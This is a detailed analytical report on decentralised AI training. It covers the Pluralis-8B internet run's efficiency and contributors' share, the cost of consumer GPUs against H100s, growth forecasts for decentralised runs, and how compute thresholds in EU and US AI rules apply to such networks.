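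1. A trainer sends a sequence of 4,096 tokens to a machine in the first stage, which runs its layers and returns the activations.
2. The trainer forwards the activations to a machine in the next stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the loss.
3. The trainer then goes back through the same machines in reverse order, and each one works out the gradient for its own layers.
4. When the machines in a stage have processed 2,048 sequences between them, each updates its own copy of the stage's weights.
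5. Every 20 updates, the machines in a stage use AsyncSPARTA to average part of their weights.

An update took about 50 seconds, so the machines averaged weights roughly every 16 minutes. Each trainer handled one sequence at a time, with 745 trainers working at once. Together they completed about 42 sequences per second, so each sequence spent about 18 seconds in the system.

The team also had to change how training limits the size of each update. A training program normally measures the length of the whole model's gradient and shrinks the gradient if its length exceeds 1. In Agora, that would have forced every stage to wait for the others at each step, so each stage limited its own gradient instead. If each of the seven stages keeps its gradient's length below 1 ÷ √7, or about 0.378, the whole gradient stays below 1. The last stage consistently had larger gradients, so the team doubled the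 limit for that stage.

#### Joining and leaving

A machine that joins partway through has to catch up first. It downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date by the time the download finishes. For the next 400 updates, it receives the averaged weights but processes no text. For another 100, it processes text to build up its optimiser's running statistics, but its weights still don't count towards the average.

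At 50 seconds per update, catching up took about seven hours. The average stay was about three days (60 machines over 34 days, divided by 669 arrivals), so if every new arrival completed the process, it took roughly a tenth of contributors' time. With this process, new machines caused no noticeable jumps in the loss.

Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, because a contributor's machine that dropped out mid-calculation would have left its whole stage without an average for part of the weights. Contributors sent in their weights and were sent the results, but they still missed many of them, most often from one of the four Pluralis machines that served their stage. The software removed any machine that failed two out of three consecutive rounds.

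The largest disruption came around update 40,000, when many contributors left at once. The loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand updates without intervention. A thousand updates took about 14 hours, so recovery probably took more than a day.

### The work of about 25 H100s

After the early phase, the system processed a steady 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing this by the combined rated speed of all the cards, which gives about 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of rated capacity. Pluralis gives 6.74 on its public dashboard for a similar 8-billion-parameter model on one server with eight H100s, so the internet run was about 63 per cent as efficient.

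The same figures show how many H100s could have replaced the network. The pooled cards had a combined rated speed equal to

39,749 ÷ 990 ≈ 40 H100s

In an ordinary cluster, one H100 would process

6.74 × 990 ≈ 6,700 tokens per second

and matching the network's speed would therefore take

170,000 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 25 H100s

About 100 machines with the combined rated speed of 40 H100s therefore did the work of 25, which would fit in four standard servers. The ratio of utilisation rates is almost the same, at 60 per cent (24 per cent for these machines and 40 per cent for the H100 server). Average speed over the full 40 days was lower, at about 145,000 tokens per second, equivalent to about 22 H100s.

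INTELLECT-1 achieved 36 to 41 per cent utilisation with up to 112 H100s connected over the internet. The two runs differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that splitting a model between single cards is considerably less efficient than giving each participant a server that holds the whole model.

#### Where the efficiency went

Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages worked almost as efficiently as an ordinary cluster. Nearly all of the loss occurred in the middle stages, which were open to contributors. These stages accounted for 70 per cent of the run's total rated speed but reached only about 20 per cent utilisation. That is about half the baseline, so the 63 per cent figure for the whole run overstates their efficiency.

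Some of this was deliberate. Every sequence passes through every stage, so the slowest stage, in this run the last one, limits the speed of the whole run. Pluralis could have added machines there, but more copies of a stage drift further apart, and the team judged that slower learning would outweigh the extra speed. Pluralis also gave the middle stages more capacity than they needed, so that the run wouldn't slow down when machines left. As a result, contributors' cards often had too little work. Agora lets a card process several waiting sequences together, which uses the chip more efficiently, but the average batch in the middle stages contained only 1.1 sequences, compared with nearly 3 in the first and last stages.

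The rest of the loss came from waiting for data. In the middle stages, a card typically spent 139 milliseconds waiting for each batch and 276 milliseconds computing. Fast cards on slow connections spent more time waiting than computing.

Latency mattered more than bandwidth. Contributors with the shortest delays processed an average of 98 batches per minute, and those with the longest processed 58. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbit/s entry requirement made no difference. A card's rated speed was also a poor predictor of throughput. The L40S, a data-centre card rated at 362 trillion FLOP per second, processed 108 batches per minute, while the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card rated at 504 trillion, processed 95. Avraham and colleagues warn that the effects of latency and card type are hard to separate, because L40S cards made up half of the machines with the shortest delays and none of those with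 the longest.

### How much the contributors added

The figure of 330 contributors' machines gives an exaggerated impression of their share of the work. It counts every machine that took part over the run, while Pluralis kept 44 machines running throughout. Each of those in the first and last stages had a rated speed of about 504 trillion FLOP per second, the same as an RTX PRO 6000. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, its machines provided

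44 × 504 ≈ 22,200 trillion FLOP per second

or 56 per cent of the total.

Its share of the work was probably larger still. At 170,000 tokens per second, every stage had to process about 2,500 sequences a minute. Contributors averaged about 80 batches a minute, so the twelve or so in each middle stage handled around 1,060 sequences:

12 × 80 × 1.1 ≈ 1,060

The four Pluralis machines in the same stage must have handled the other 1,400 or so. The middle stages did about 56 per cent of the system's useful arithmetic, and contributors did a little over 40 per cent of that, or roughly a quarter of the total. Their share equals the output of about six H100s in an ordinary cluster, fewer than one standard server holds. The estimate is rough because the average of 80 gives a machine that stayed for a few hours the same weight as one that stayed for weeks. The true share could be closer to a third.

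Early figures from the dashboard support this. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 updates, with eight machines per stage. On 19 May, as contributors began to join, its machines still supplied 92 per cent of the rated speed, and the system processed 122,000 tokens per second. Pluralis alone could therefore have finished the run at roughly two-thirds of the eventual speed. After opening the run, it halved the number of its machines in each middle stage and doubled the number in the last stage.

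Pluralis limited the run to 60 contributors at a time, and it reached that limit within two days. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, but only 208 got in, typically after waiting about six hours. A lack of willing contributors was therefore not the constraint at this scale. But the run doesn't show whether Agora could have used several hundred machines at once, which would have required either many more copies of each stage or many more stages.

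Contributors also depended on Pluralis for coordination. The company's admission service assigned each machine to a stage, and its staff adjusted the number of trainers and gave them text to process. Each contributor held only one stage, but Pluralis had machines in all seven and saved copies of the weights every 500 updates, so it had the complete model. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and they present it as a step towards models that no single party fully possesses.

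### How many of the machines were home computers

Pluralis admitted only consumer and workstation cards and the L40S, partly to make the test harder. Gaming cards accounted for 55 per cent of the 330 machines, but they made up a smaller share of the machines connected at any one time, presumably because machines with gaming cards tended to stay for shorter periods:

| Share of contributors' connected machines | Late May | Late June |
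|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 32% | 9% |
| RTX 5090 | 17% | 31% |
| L40S (data centre) | 29% | 35% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 17% | 23% |

Gaming cards fell from 49 to 40 per cent of the connected machines, and the L40S became the most common card. Contributors' cards averaged between 46 and 51 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. Gaming cards provided only about an eighth of the network's total capacity, based on rated speeds of about 165 trillion FLOP per second for an RTX 4090 and about 210 trillion for an RTX 5090.

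The entry requirements ruled out most home computers. A machine needed a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a 200 Mbit/s connection and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The RAM requirement was high because Agora keeps the optimiser's records there, which frees memory on the card. Pluralis' *Requirements*, a participant guide that lists the same hardware minimums, also restricts participation to North America.

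Contributors' machines had far more memory than required. The median machine had 504 GB of RAM, which is common in servers, while gaming computers usually have 16 to 64 GB. A customer who rents one card in a large server may see the whole machine's memory. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s, and the median delay was 28 milliseconds.

A participant using a gaming card may be renting it rather than running it at home. Pluralis' *Setup Guides* advise people without a suitable card to rent one, and at three of the six providers they list, the cheapest option is an RTX 4090. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the participants in the company's runs as a mixture of home computers, cloud servers and small operators on rental marketplaces. The company has not published the proportions for Pluralis-8B.

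Slower home connections might have been usable. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor's traffic peaks at about 186 Mbit/s, of which 40 Mbit/s is a steady flow of activations and their gradients and the rest is a short burst for averaging weights. A typical 60 Mbit/s home upload could carry the steady flow, but the averaging would take longer. In simulations of 50 and 100 Mbit/s connections with a 100-millisecond delay, more averaging rounds were incomplete, although nearly all of the data still arrived. The 200 Mbit/s requirement therefore leaves some margin, but the run provides no evidence about slower connections.

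The run also provides little evidence about hostile participants. The admission service was designed to reject altered software and bar identified troublemakers, but Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora lists defences against people who join to disrupt training as future work. Pluralis-8B had no equivalent of Covenant-72B's scoring system, which tested whether each participant's update improved the model.

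### What the loss curve measures

Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41. To judge whether the conditions had harmed learning, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on the same text in a dedicated cluster of identical, reliable machines. The reference model's loss was slightly lower. Pluralis-8B's loss curve was more jagged, especially early on, but the two curves otherwise stayed close together.

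This is good evidence that unreliable machines and incomplete averaging did little damage, but the comparison doesn't measure the harm from compression. The reference model used the same subspace compression and the same partial averaging of weights as Pluralis-8B, so any harm they did would affect both curves equally. Measuring that harm in this run would require an ordinary model trained on the same text. Pluralis's separate experiments suggest that compression does little damage. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that compressed models performed about as well as ordinary ones at 8 billion parameters. In the company's later experiments with 1 billion parameters, compression did no visible harm, but those runs lasted only about 10,000 updates.

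The reference run also ended after 27,000 of the 60,000 updates, so it doesn't cover the later period when many contributors left at once, or show whether a small gap would have grown.

Pluralis-8B's final loss is probably higher than it needed to be. Developers normally shrink the optimiser's steps towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. The team scheduled 154,900 updates, enough to process the entire 1.3-trillion-token collection, but stopped at 60,000, when the steps were still more than 60 per cent of their maximum size. At the same speed, the full schedule would have taken about three and a half months.

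The team judged the run by loss rather than benchmark scores and did not aim to produce a leading model. Loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so the run's loss of 2.41 can't be compared with results for INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B. There is therefore much less evidence that the finished model is useful than there is for those two.

Between averaging steps, the copies of each stage drifted apart slightly faster than their common average moved. Avraham and colleagues conclude from this that averaging more often, perhaps every 10 updates, could help. They measured this drift only on Pluralis's own machines, and contributors' copies probably drifted further.

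### The runs before and after

Pluralis's earlier run, Node0-7.5B, came closer to the idea of many people pooling ordinary computers. It took place in September 2025 and involved more than 1,700 consumer cards around the world over its course, according to Snewin. Many participants had connections slower than 100 Mbit/s. The entry requirements were also lower. *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from Spheron, which rents out graphics cards, lists 16 GB of card memory and recommends 16 GB of RAM.

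| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 36 billion | 500 billion |
| Compute by the usual formula | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Duration | over 3 weeks | 40 days |
| Average speed, tokens per second | under 20,000 | about 145,000 |
| Minimum card memory | 16 GB | 24 GB |

Node0 was at least seven times slower than Pluralis-8B and used a sixteenth of the compute. Machines had to exchange compressed gradients at every update, and these exchanges often failed. Some machines combined their results with only a tenth of the others in their stage. Snewin reports that the loss still fell to 2.75 and followed that of a central comparison run.

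Most participants contributed very little. Of the 303 that Snewin counts as active, 78 contributed more than an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP) each. An RTX 5090 at 20 per cent utilisation would perform one exaFLOP in less than seven hours. The other 225 therefore contributed at most 225 exaFLOP between them, or about 14 per cent of the total. The number of cards is a better measure of how many people tried the system than of how much computing they supplied.

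Some of the improvement between the two runs came from better algorithms, especially averaging in the background instead of waiting at every update. But Pluralis also raised the entry requirements and limited the number of contributors, so the two runs can't show how well the newer software would work on the slower machines that took part in Node0.

The company followed Pluralis-8B with Pluralis-13B in September 2026. The run processed 62.4 billion tokens, and the company describes it as a test of a new version of Agora. By the usual formula, training a 13-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the figure for Pluralis-8B. In the new version of Agora, machines pass activations directly to one another, without a trainer in between. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* also describes averaging every 5 updates instead of every 20.

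Coordination has become more centralised. In Pluralis-8B, the machines jointly maintained a directory of which machines were present and how far each stage had progressed. Lookups took about ten times longer once contributors with slow connections had joined. The new version replaces the directory with a central service on Pluralis's own servers, where every machine has to register and report its progress.

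## How much compute could be pooled, how long a run would take and what it would cost

The Pluralis-8B network performed 3.08 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days, so its average speed was

3.08 × 10²² ÷ 3.46 million seconds ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

European rules use a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and American rules use 10²⁶. At this speed, the network would take about 36 years to reach the European threshold and about 360 years to reach the American one. The table compares the network with Covenant-72B's network of data-centre chips, which ran at about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and with Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, which Epoch AI puts at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

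| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Pluralis-8B's pace | 3.6 years | 36 years | 360 years |
| Time at Covenant-72B's pace | 5.5 months | 4.5 years | 45 years |
| Time at the Fairwater site | 1 hour | 9 hours | 4 days |
| Pluralis-8B networks needed to finish in 40 days | 32 | 325 | 3,250 |
| Machines in those networks | 3,400 | 34,000 | 340,000 |

The machine counts assume the same mix of company and contributor machines as in Pluralis-8B, where the company's 44 machines, out of about 104 connected at any one time, did about three-quarters of the work. If contributors' machines had to do all of it, matching the network's speed would take about 240 of them. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 78,000 in 40 days, or about 31,000 in 100 days.

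A modest data-centre cluster is much faster than any of these networks. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on donated hardware in August 2026. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 792 chips in 11 Nvidia racks for about three months. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the finish date for pretraining. Pluralis-8B's network would have needed nearly ten years for the same run.

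### Whether the pace would hold in a larger network

Multiplying the hardware by 325 gives 325 times the speed only if each machine stays as productive as before. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would make this easier, because wider layers need less communication per unit of computation. The compression may also improve with model size. Their 1-billion-parameter test model sent 40 numbers per token instead of 2,048, while Pluralis-8B sent about 51 instead of 5,120.

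By their reasoning, averaging the weights doesn't get harder either, because a machine that holds twice as many parameters has twice as much to send but also takes twice as long over each training step. This holds only if the batch size and the number of machines stay the same. An organiser who adds machines to finish sooner shortens every step.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. That model needs about 34 times as much arithmetic per token as Pluralis-8B, so with 325 times the hardware and the same batch, a step would take 5 seconds instead of 50, leaving a tenth of the time for averaging. To get back to 50-second steps, the organiser would have to raise the batch from 8.4 million tokens to over 80 million, somewhat more than the 63 million that DeepSeek-V3 used. A batch that large seems feasible for a model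 of this size.

Card memory is a bigger problem. Pluralis-8B put about 1.2 billion parameters on each card. At that rate, 290 billion parameters would take about 240 pipeline stages instead of 7, with about 140 machines in each. At the contributors' median delay of 28 milliseconds, each sequence would spend more than 13 seconds in transit, compared with 0.4 seconds in Pluralis-8B. The system could hide this delay by keeping more sequences in progress. However, Avraham and colleagues found that the directory the machines use to find one another slows down disproportionately as it grows. They also limited their last stage to 16 machines because more copies of the stage would drift further apart, and nobody has tested a stage with 140.

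Fewer, larger stages would reduce the delays, but they would require cards with more memory, and new machines would take longer to download their share of the model. The 325-fold figure is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't include any loss from having more replicas.

### Renting consumer cards or H100s

Speed is a matter of money for an organiser who rents. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $0.48 an hour for an RTX 4090, $0.72 for an RTX 5090 and $3.92 for an H100. The comparison below applies these prices to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the size of Covenant-72B. It rests on five assumptions:

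- H100s in one cluster reach 40 per cent utilisation, the baseline for Pluralis-8B. Consumer cards reach 20 per cent, as the stages open to contributors did.
- Rent includes electricity, and the customer pays for idle hours. The 20 per cent figure already covers time that cards spend waiting for data or for work.
- The H100 cluster needs 10 per cent more hours because of faults and restarts. The consumer network gets no such allowance, because Pluralis measured its utilisation while machines were joining and leaving.
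- Coordination costs $0.5 million. Pluralis-8B used 745 trainers, the programs that pass text between machines. At the same ratio, this run would need 23 million trainer-hours, at an assumed 2 cents each.
- The last row adds 25 per cent for lost learning efficiency, in line with the controlled experiments on eight replicas.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.48 | $0.72 | $3.92 |
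| Rated speed, trillion FLOP per second | 165 | 210 | 990 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Card-hours | 8.4 million | 6.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Rent | $4.0 million | $4.8 million | $2.7 million |
| Faults and restarts | – | – | $0.3 million |
| Coordination | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | – |
| Total | $4.5 million | $5.3 million | $3.0 million |
| Total with 25% more compute | $5.7 million | $6.6 million | – |

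Rented consumer cards would cost 50 to 75 per cent more than H100s for the same arithmetic, and about twice as much for an equally good model. For the same rated speed, an RTX 4090 costs 27 per cent less to rent than an H100 and an RTX 5090 costs 13 per cent less, but neither discount makes up for getting about half the utilisation. The L40S, the most common contributor card by the end of the Pluralis-8B run, costs $1.60 an hour, which is more than an H100 for the same rated speed.

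An RTX 4090 would need about 32 per cent utilisation to break even, and an RTX 5090 about 38 per cent. These figures are plausible, since Pluralis's own machines reached 36 to 39 per cent in the first and last stages, but those machines had data-centre connections and a steady supply of work.

Cheaper rental terms could also close the gap. Providers sell interruptible "spot" capacity at a median discount of about 46 per cent, according to Sarı. A network designed to handle machines dropping out can use this capacity freely, while an ordinary cluster has to stop and restart. At that discount, the RTX 4090 total falls to about $2.7 million. H100s reserved in advance, at $3.26 an hour, would cost $2.5 million, so the two options cost about the same before accounting for any loss of learning efficiency. Prices also vary so much between providers that the choice of provider can matter more than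 the choice of card. At Lium, one of the companies in the index, H100s cost $1.79 an hour, which would cut the total to $1.4 million.

An organiser might still choose consumer cards because nothing else is available. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in H100 rental prices. It attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital. In early November, 57 per cent of the RTX 4090 listings in Sarı's data were confirmed as available, compared with 30 per cent for the H100 and 15 per cent for the B200. These are percentages of listings, not chips, and many other listings don't give their stock status.

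#### Cards that people already own

If contributors use their own idle cards, the main cost is electricity. Suppose that a computer with an RTX 5090 draws 600 watts on average and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each computer then uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, and the whole run uses about $0.7 million. Coordination brings the total to $1.2 million, less than half the cost of renting H100s on demand. Volunteers would pay most of this through their electricity bills, and the organiser would pay only for coordination.

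Contributors who want to be paid are harder to satisfy. The organiser could offer up to 38 cents an hour for an RTX 5090 before the run cost more than renting H100s on demand. After paying for electricity, the owner would keep about 28 cents an hour, or $200 a month if the computer ran constantly. At that rate, a card bought for $6,599 in November 2026 would take 2.7 years to pay for itself. The same card rents for 72 cents an hour on the open market, so an owner would probably earn more there, even after the marketplace's commission.

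Buying gaming cards for a run makes even less sense. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would take about 28,000 RTX 5090s at 20 per cent utilisation, or about 2,900 H100s at 40 per cent. The 5090s would cost about $180 million and draw up to 16 megawatts, while the H100s would cost $70–90 million and draw about 2 megawatts.

### Who would supply the machines

The 3.3 million requests to join Pluralis-8B came from only 612 internet addresses. Avraham and colleagues counted every attempt, and many machines tried thousands of times, so the 99.98 per cent refusal rate does not show that there is a large pool of willing contributors. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need tens of thousands of machines.

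Some commercial networks already have that many. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad, an American company, lists more than 60,000 consumer cards active each day. If every one were an RTX 4090 running all day at 20 per cent utilisation, they could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The real figure would be much lower, because a card that is active on a given day may be available for only a few hours, and many gaming cards are slower or have less memory.

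Far Labs and Evolving Edge, the two start-ups in the Tom's Hardware article, also want these cards, but for inference (running finished models). Inference, like generating answers for reinforcement learning, suits home computers better than pretraining does, and inference companies can probably outbid training projects.

Appealing to a shared cause is the oldest of several ways projects have tried to motivate contributors. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer run on consumer hardware that took 22 days. One server with eight V100s, an older data-centre chip, would have needed more than three months, so the volunteers' hardware was as fast as four or five such servers.

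Cryptocurrency payments attracted much more powerful machines to Covenant-72B, but the value of those payments depends on confidence in the network. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, BlockEden.xyz called the remaining participants' plan for a trillion-parameter model a bet that the payment system mattered more than the people who had built it. The model that followed in August was much smaller, which is not encouraging for that bet.

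Pluralis proposes that contributors share ownership of the model. If no contributor holds all the weights, nobody can copy the model and leave, so the group could charge people to use it and divide the income. Avraham and colleagues think this could make open participation financially sustainable. It requires a model that people will pay for, and an 8-billion-parameter model whose training stopped early is far from being one.

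### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened in 2026

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. Decentralised runs were therefore gaining on the frontier by a factor of 4 each year, from about 1,000 times behind. The time to catch up is the t that satisfies

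4^t = 1,000

which is about five years. Epoch AI gives five and a half, presumably from unrounded figures.

Bandwidth did not seem likely to stop decentralised training from growing for that long. Epoch AI calculated that INTELLECT-1's methods could train a model 8 times larger if they sent 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones and left out three-quarters of them, and that communicating in the background would allow another doubling. The best amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so compute rises with the square of model size. A model 16 times larger would therefore need about 250 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

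Finding enough chips looked harder, and for this the forecast used three comparisons:

| Comparison | Calculation | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins | peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Bitcoin | the network's $30 billion of equipment, spent on AI chips instead | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Idle AI chips | 1 per cent of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents, at 30% utilisation for 100 days | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

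Epoch AI did not put a number on the third comparison, and the 1 per cent is only an illustration.

Folding@home is the closest example of a network of home computers, but it peaked during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, when people had an unusually strong reason to help. Its machines also worked on separate simulations and hardly had to communicate. However, gaming cards are much faster now than in 2020. A reasonable estimate of what volunteers might provide for a popular cause seems to be 2 × 10²⁵, though this is probably optimistic for model training.

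Bitcoin mining chips can't train models, but the comparison suggests that financial rewards can attract tens of billions of dollars to a network with no central owner. However, the $30 billion estimate is based on the costs of IREN, a company that builds industrial mining sites, and includes $750,000 per megawatt for the sites. At the efficiency IREN assumes, the whole network would draw about 14 gigawatts. A training network that grew in the same way would consist largely of data centres.

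The world's idle AI chips are mostly in data centres too, and since the 2026 shortage there are probably fewer of them.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Three to six years would be right for growth of 4 times a year, the rate at which decentralised runs were gaining on the frontier. With the correction, decentralised training would reach even the highest of these limits about two years before it would have caught up with the frontier. This strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

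Growth in 2026 has so far fallen short of the trend, which also supports that conclusion. The largest decentralised runs at the end of 2025 used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so growth of 20 times a year would have produced one of about 10²⁵ by now. The largest completed run is still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and it was already under way when the forecast appeared. One year is a short period for a field with so few projects, and a single large run could return growth to the trend.

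Runs on mostly consumer cards grew faster for a while, increasing 16-fold from Node0 to Pluralis-8B. But both runs came from one company, and its next run was smaller.

The gap between decentralized and frontier training runs has probably widened. Epoch AI treated xAI's Grok 4 as the largest model of 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would put the largest run of 2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. This is an extrapolation, because developers seldom publish these figures, but the hardware for such a run exists at the Fairwater site, which could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

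### Why a very long run doesn't help

A small network could in principle reach any compute threshold by running long enough, but in practice a run started later with better hardware and software would overtake it.

Suppose that the speed available to a project doubles every year. A network that started a 10²⁵ FLOP run today would take 36 years to finish it. If it waited about 4.6 years, it would be 25 times faster and would finish the same run in another 1.4 years, six years from now.

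The same reasoning gives a maximum sensible length for any run. If speed grows by a factor of g each year, then a run that has to finish on a fixed date and lasts L years must start with hardware that is L years old. The work it completes is proportional to

L × g^(−L)

which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln(g). Starting any earlier means using slower machines for longer and getting less done.

| Yearly growth in available speed | Longest sensible run |
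|---|---|
| 2 times | 17 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months |
| 20 times | 4 months |

Pluralis's own runs show the effect. Node0 processed fewer than 20,000 tokens per second in September 2025. At that rate, 500 billion tokens would have taken more than nine months. Pluralis-8B started in mid-May 2026 and had processed that many by 23 June.

The formula assumes that a run keeps the machines it started with. A decentralised network can add faster ones during the run, so it can reasonably train for somewhat longer. But the model's design can't easily be changed once training has started, and the finished model would have to compete with newer ones built on better data and methods, so training one model for ten years is not a realistic way to make up for a lack of machines. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a year would require about 36 times the speed of the Pluralis-8B network, and more if the larger network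 were less efficient.

### Ten gigawatts over dedicated fibre

Most of these difficulties come from slow connections and scattered ownership rather than from distance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a case in which one company trains a model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect the sites.

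Together the sites would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million chips. At 30 per cent utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, which is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That would be enough, for example, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion process each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange complete gradients after every update. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would take about 1.8 million updates of just under 5 seconds each. To keep the slowdown below 5 per cent, the sites would have to exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second.

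Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending a gradient with 72 trillion entries, at 16 bits each, over a link of 6 million Gbit/s takes another 192 milliseconds:

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The total is about 0.22 seconds. Even if none of the communication overlapped with computing, the run would last at most five days longer than in a single data centre. Because the sites would combine their gradients at every step, the model would learn exactly as it would in one data centre, without the quality loss that comes from infrequent synchronisation.

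Each of these links would carry as much data as 100 million home connections with 60 Mbit/s uploads. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together, that is less than half of 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, which would be about $90 billion. The computing racks would cost another $150 billion.

Nobody has trained a model on this scale, and the study assumes that the company can already coordinate hundreds of thousands of chips within each site. Smaller tests support the basic idea of training one model across distant sites. For example, NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

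The main reason to spread training across several sites is access to electricity, as with existing multi-site runs. American utilities can take more than 55 months to process a connection request above 200 megawatts, and they worry about building power lines for a single customer that might go bankrupt. But extra sites require more permits, add points of failure and make it harder to use training methods that need heavy communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for, and to link several only when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. Each linked site would still use between hundreds of megawatts and a few gigawatts.

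## What current and proposed rules measure, and who could slip outside them

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States apply to a model once its training compute passes a set amount, wherever the chips are, so a large enough run over the internet would fall under the same rules as one in a data centre. An authority would have difficulty learning that the run existed and finding someone to hold responsible for it.

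Other rules and proposals apply to computing clusters above a certain size. The American versions count only machines in one place, so a scattered network could fall outside them no matter how much computation it performed.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Model threshold, FLOP | Cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for strict ones | none |
| California's SB 53 | in force | 10²⁶ | none |
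| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | none |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | bill in committee | 10²⁶ | none |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ FLOP per second in one data centre |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | proposal | 10²² for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban | 16 H100-equivalents |

### Laws that count a model's training compute

The EU's duties fall on a model's provider, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), summarized in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), explain how the two thresholds apply. A model that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its provider must keep technical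 documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will.

INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below the lower threshold. Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B are above it, so they would count as general-purpose models if someone offered them in the EU. Releasing a model under a free and open licence removes some documentation duties, but the provider still needs the data summary and the copyright policy. No internet run has come near 10²⁵ FLOP, and Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that.

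The Commission's rules for counting compute leave out arithmetic that a system repeats only to save memory, so the extra third that Pluralis's software adds by repeating forward passes would not count. The rules do include the generation of synthetic training data, even data that the developer later discards. In reinforcement learning over the internet, most of the arithmetic that counts might therefore take place on contributors' machines.

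An estimate also has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, which could be hard for an open network's organisers. In the early test of Gauntlet, Covenant-72B's scoring system, the organisers could say only that participants had processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, a range too wide for any single figure to be within 30 per cent of both ends.

California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, and both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. California's law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and any restrictions, and must tell the state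 about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch".

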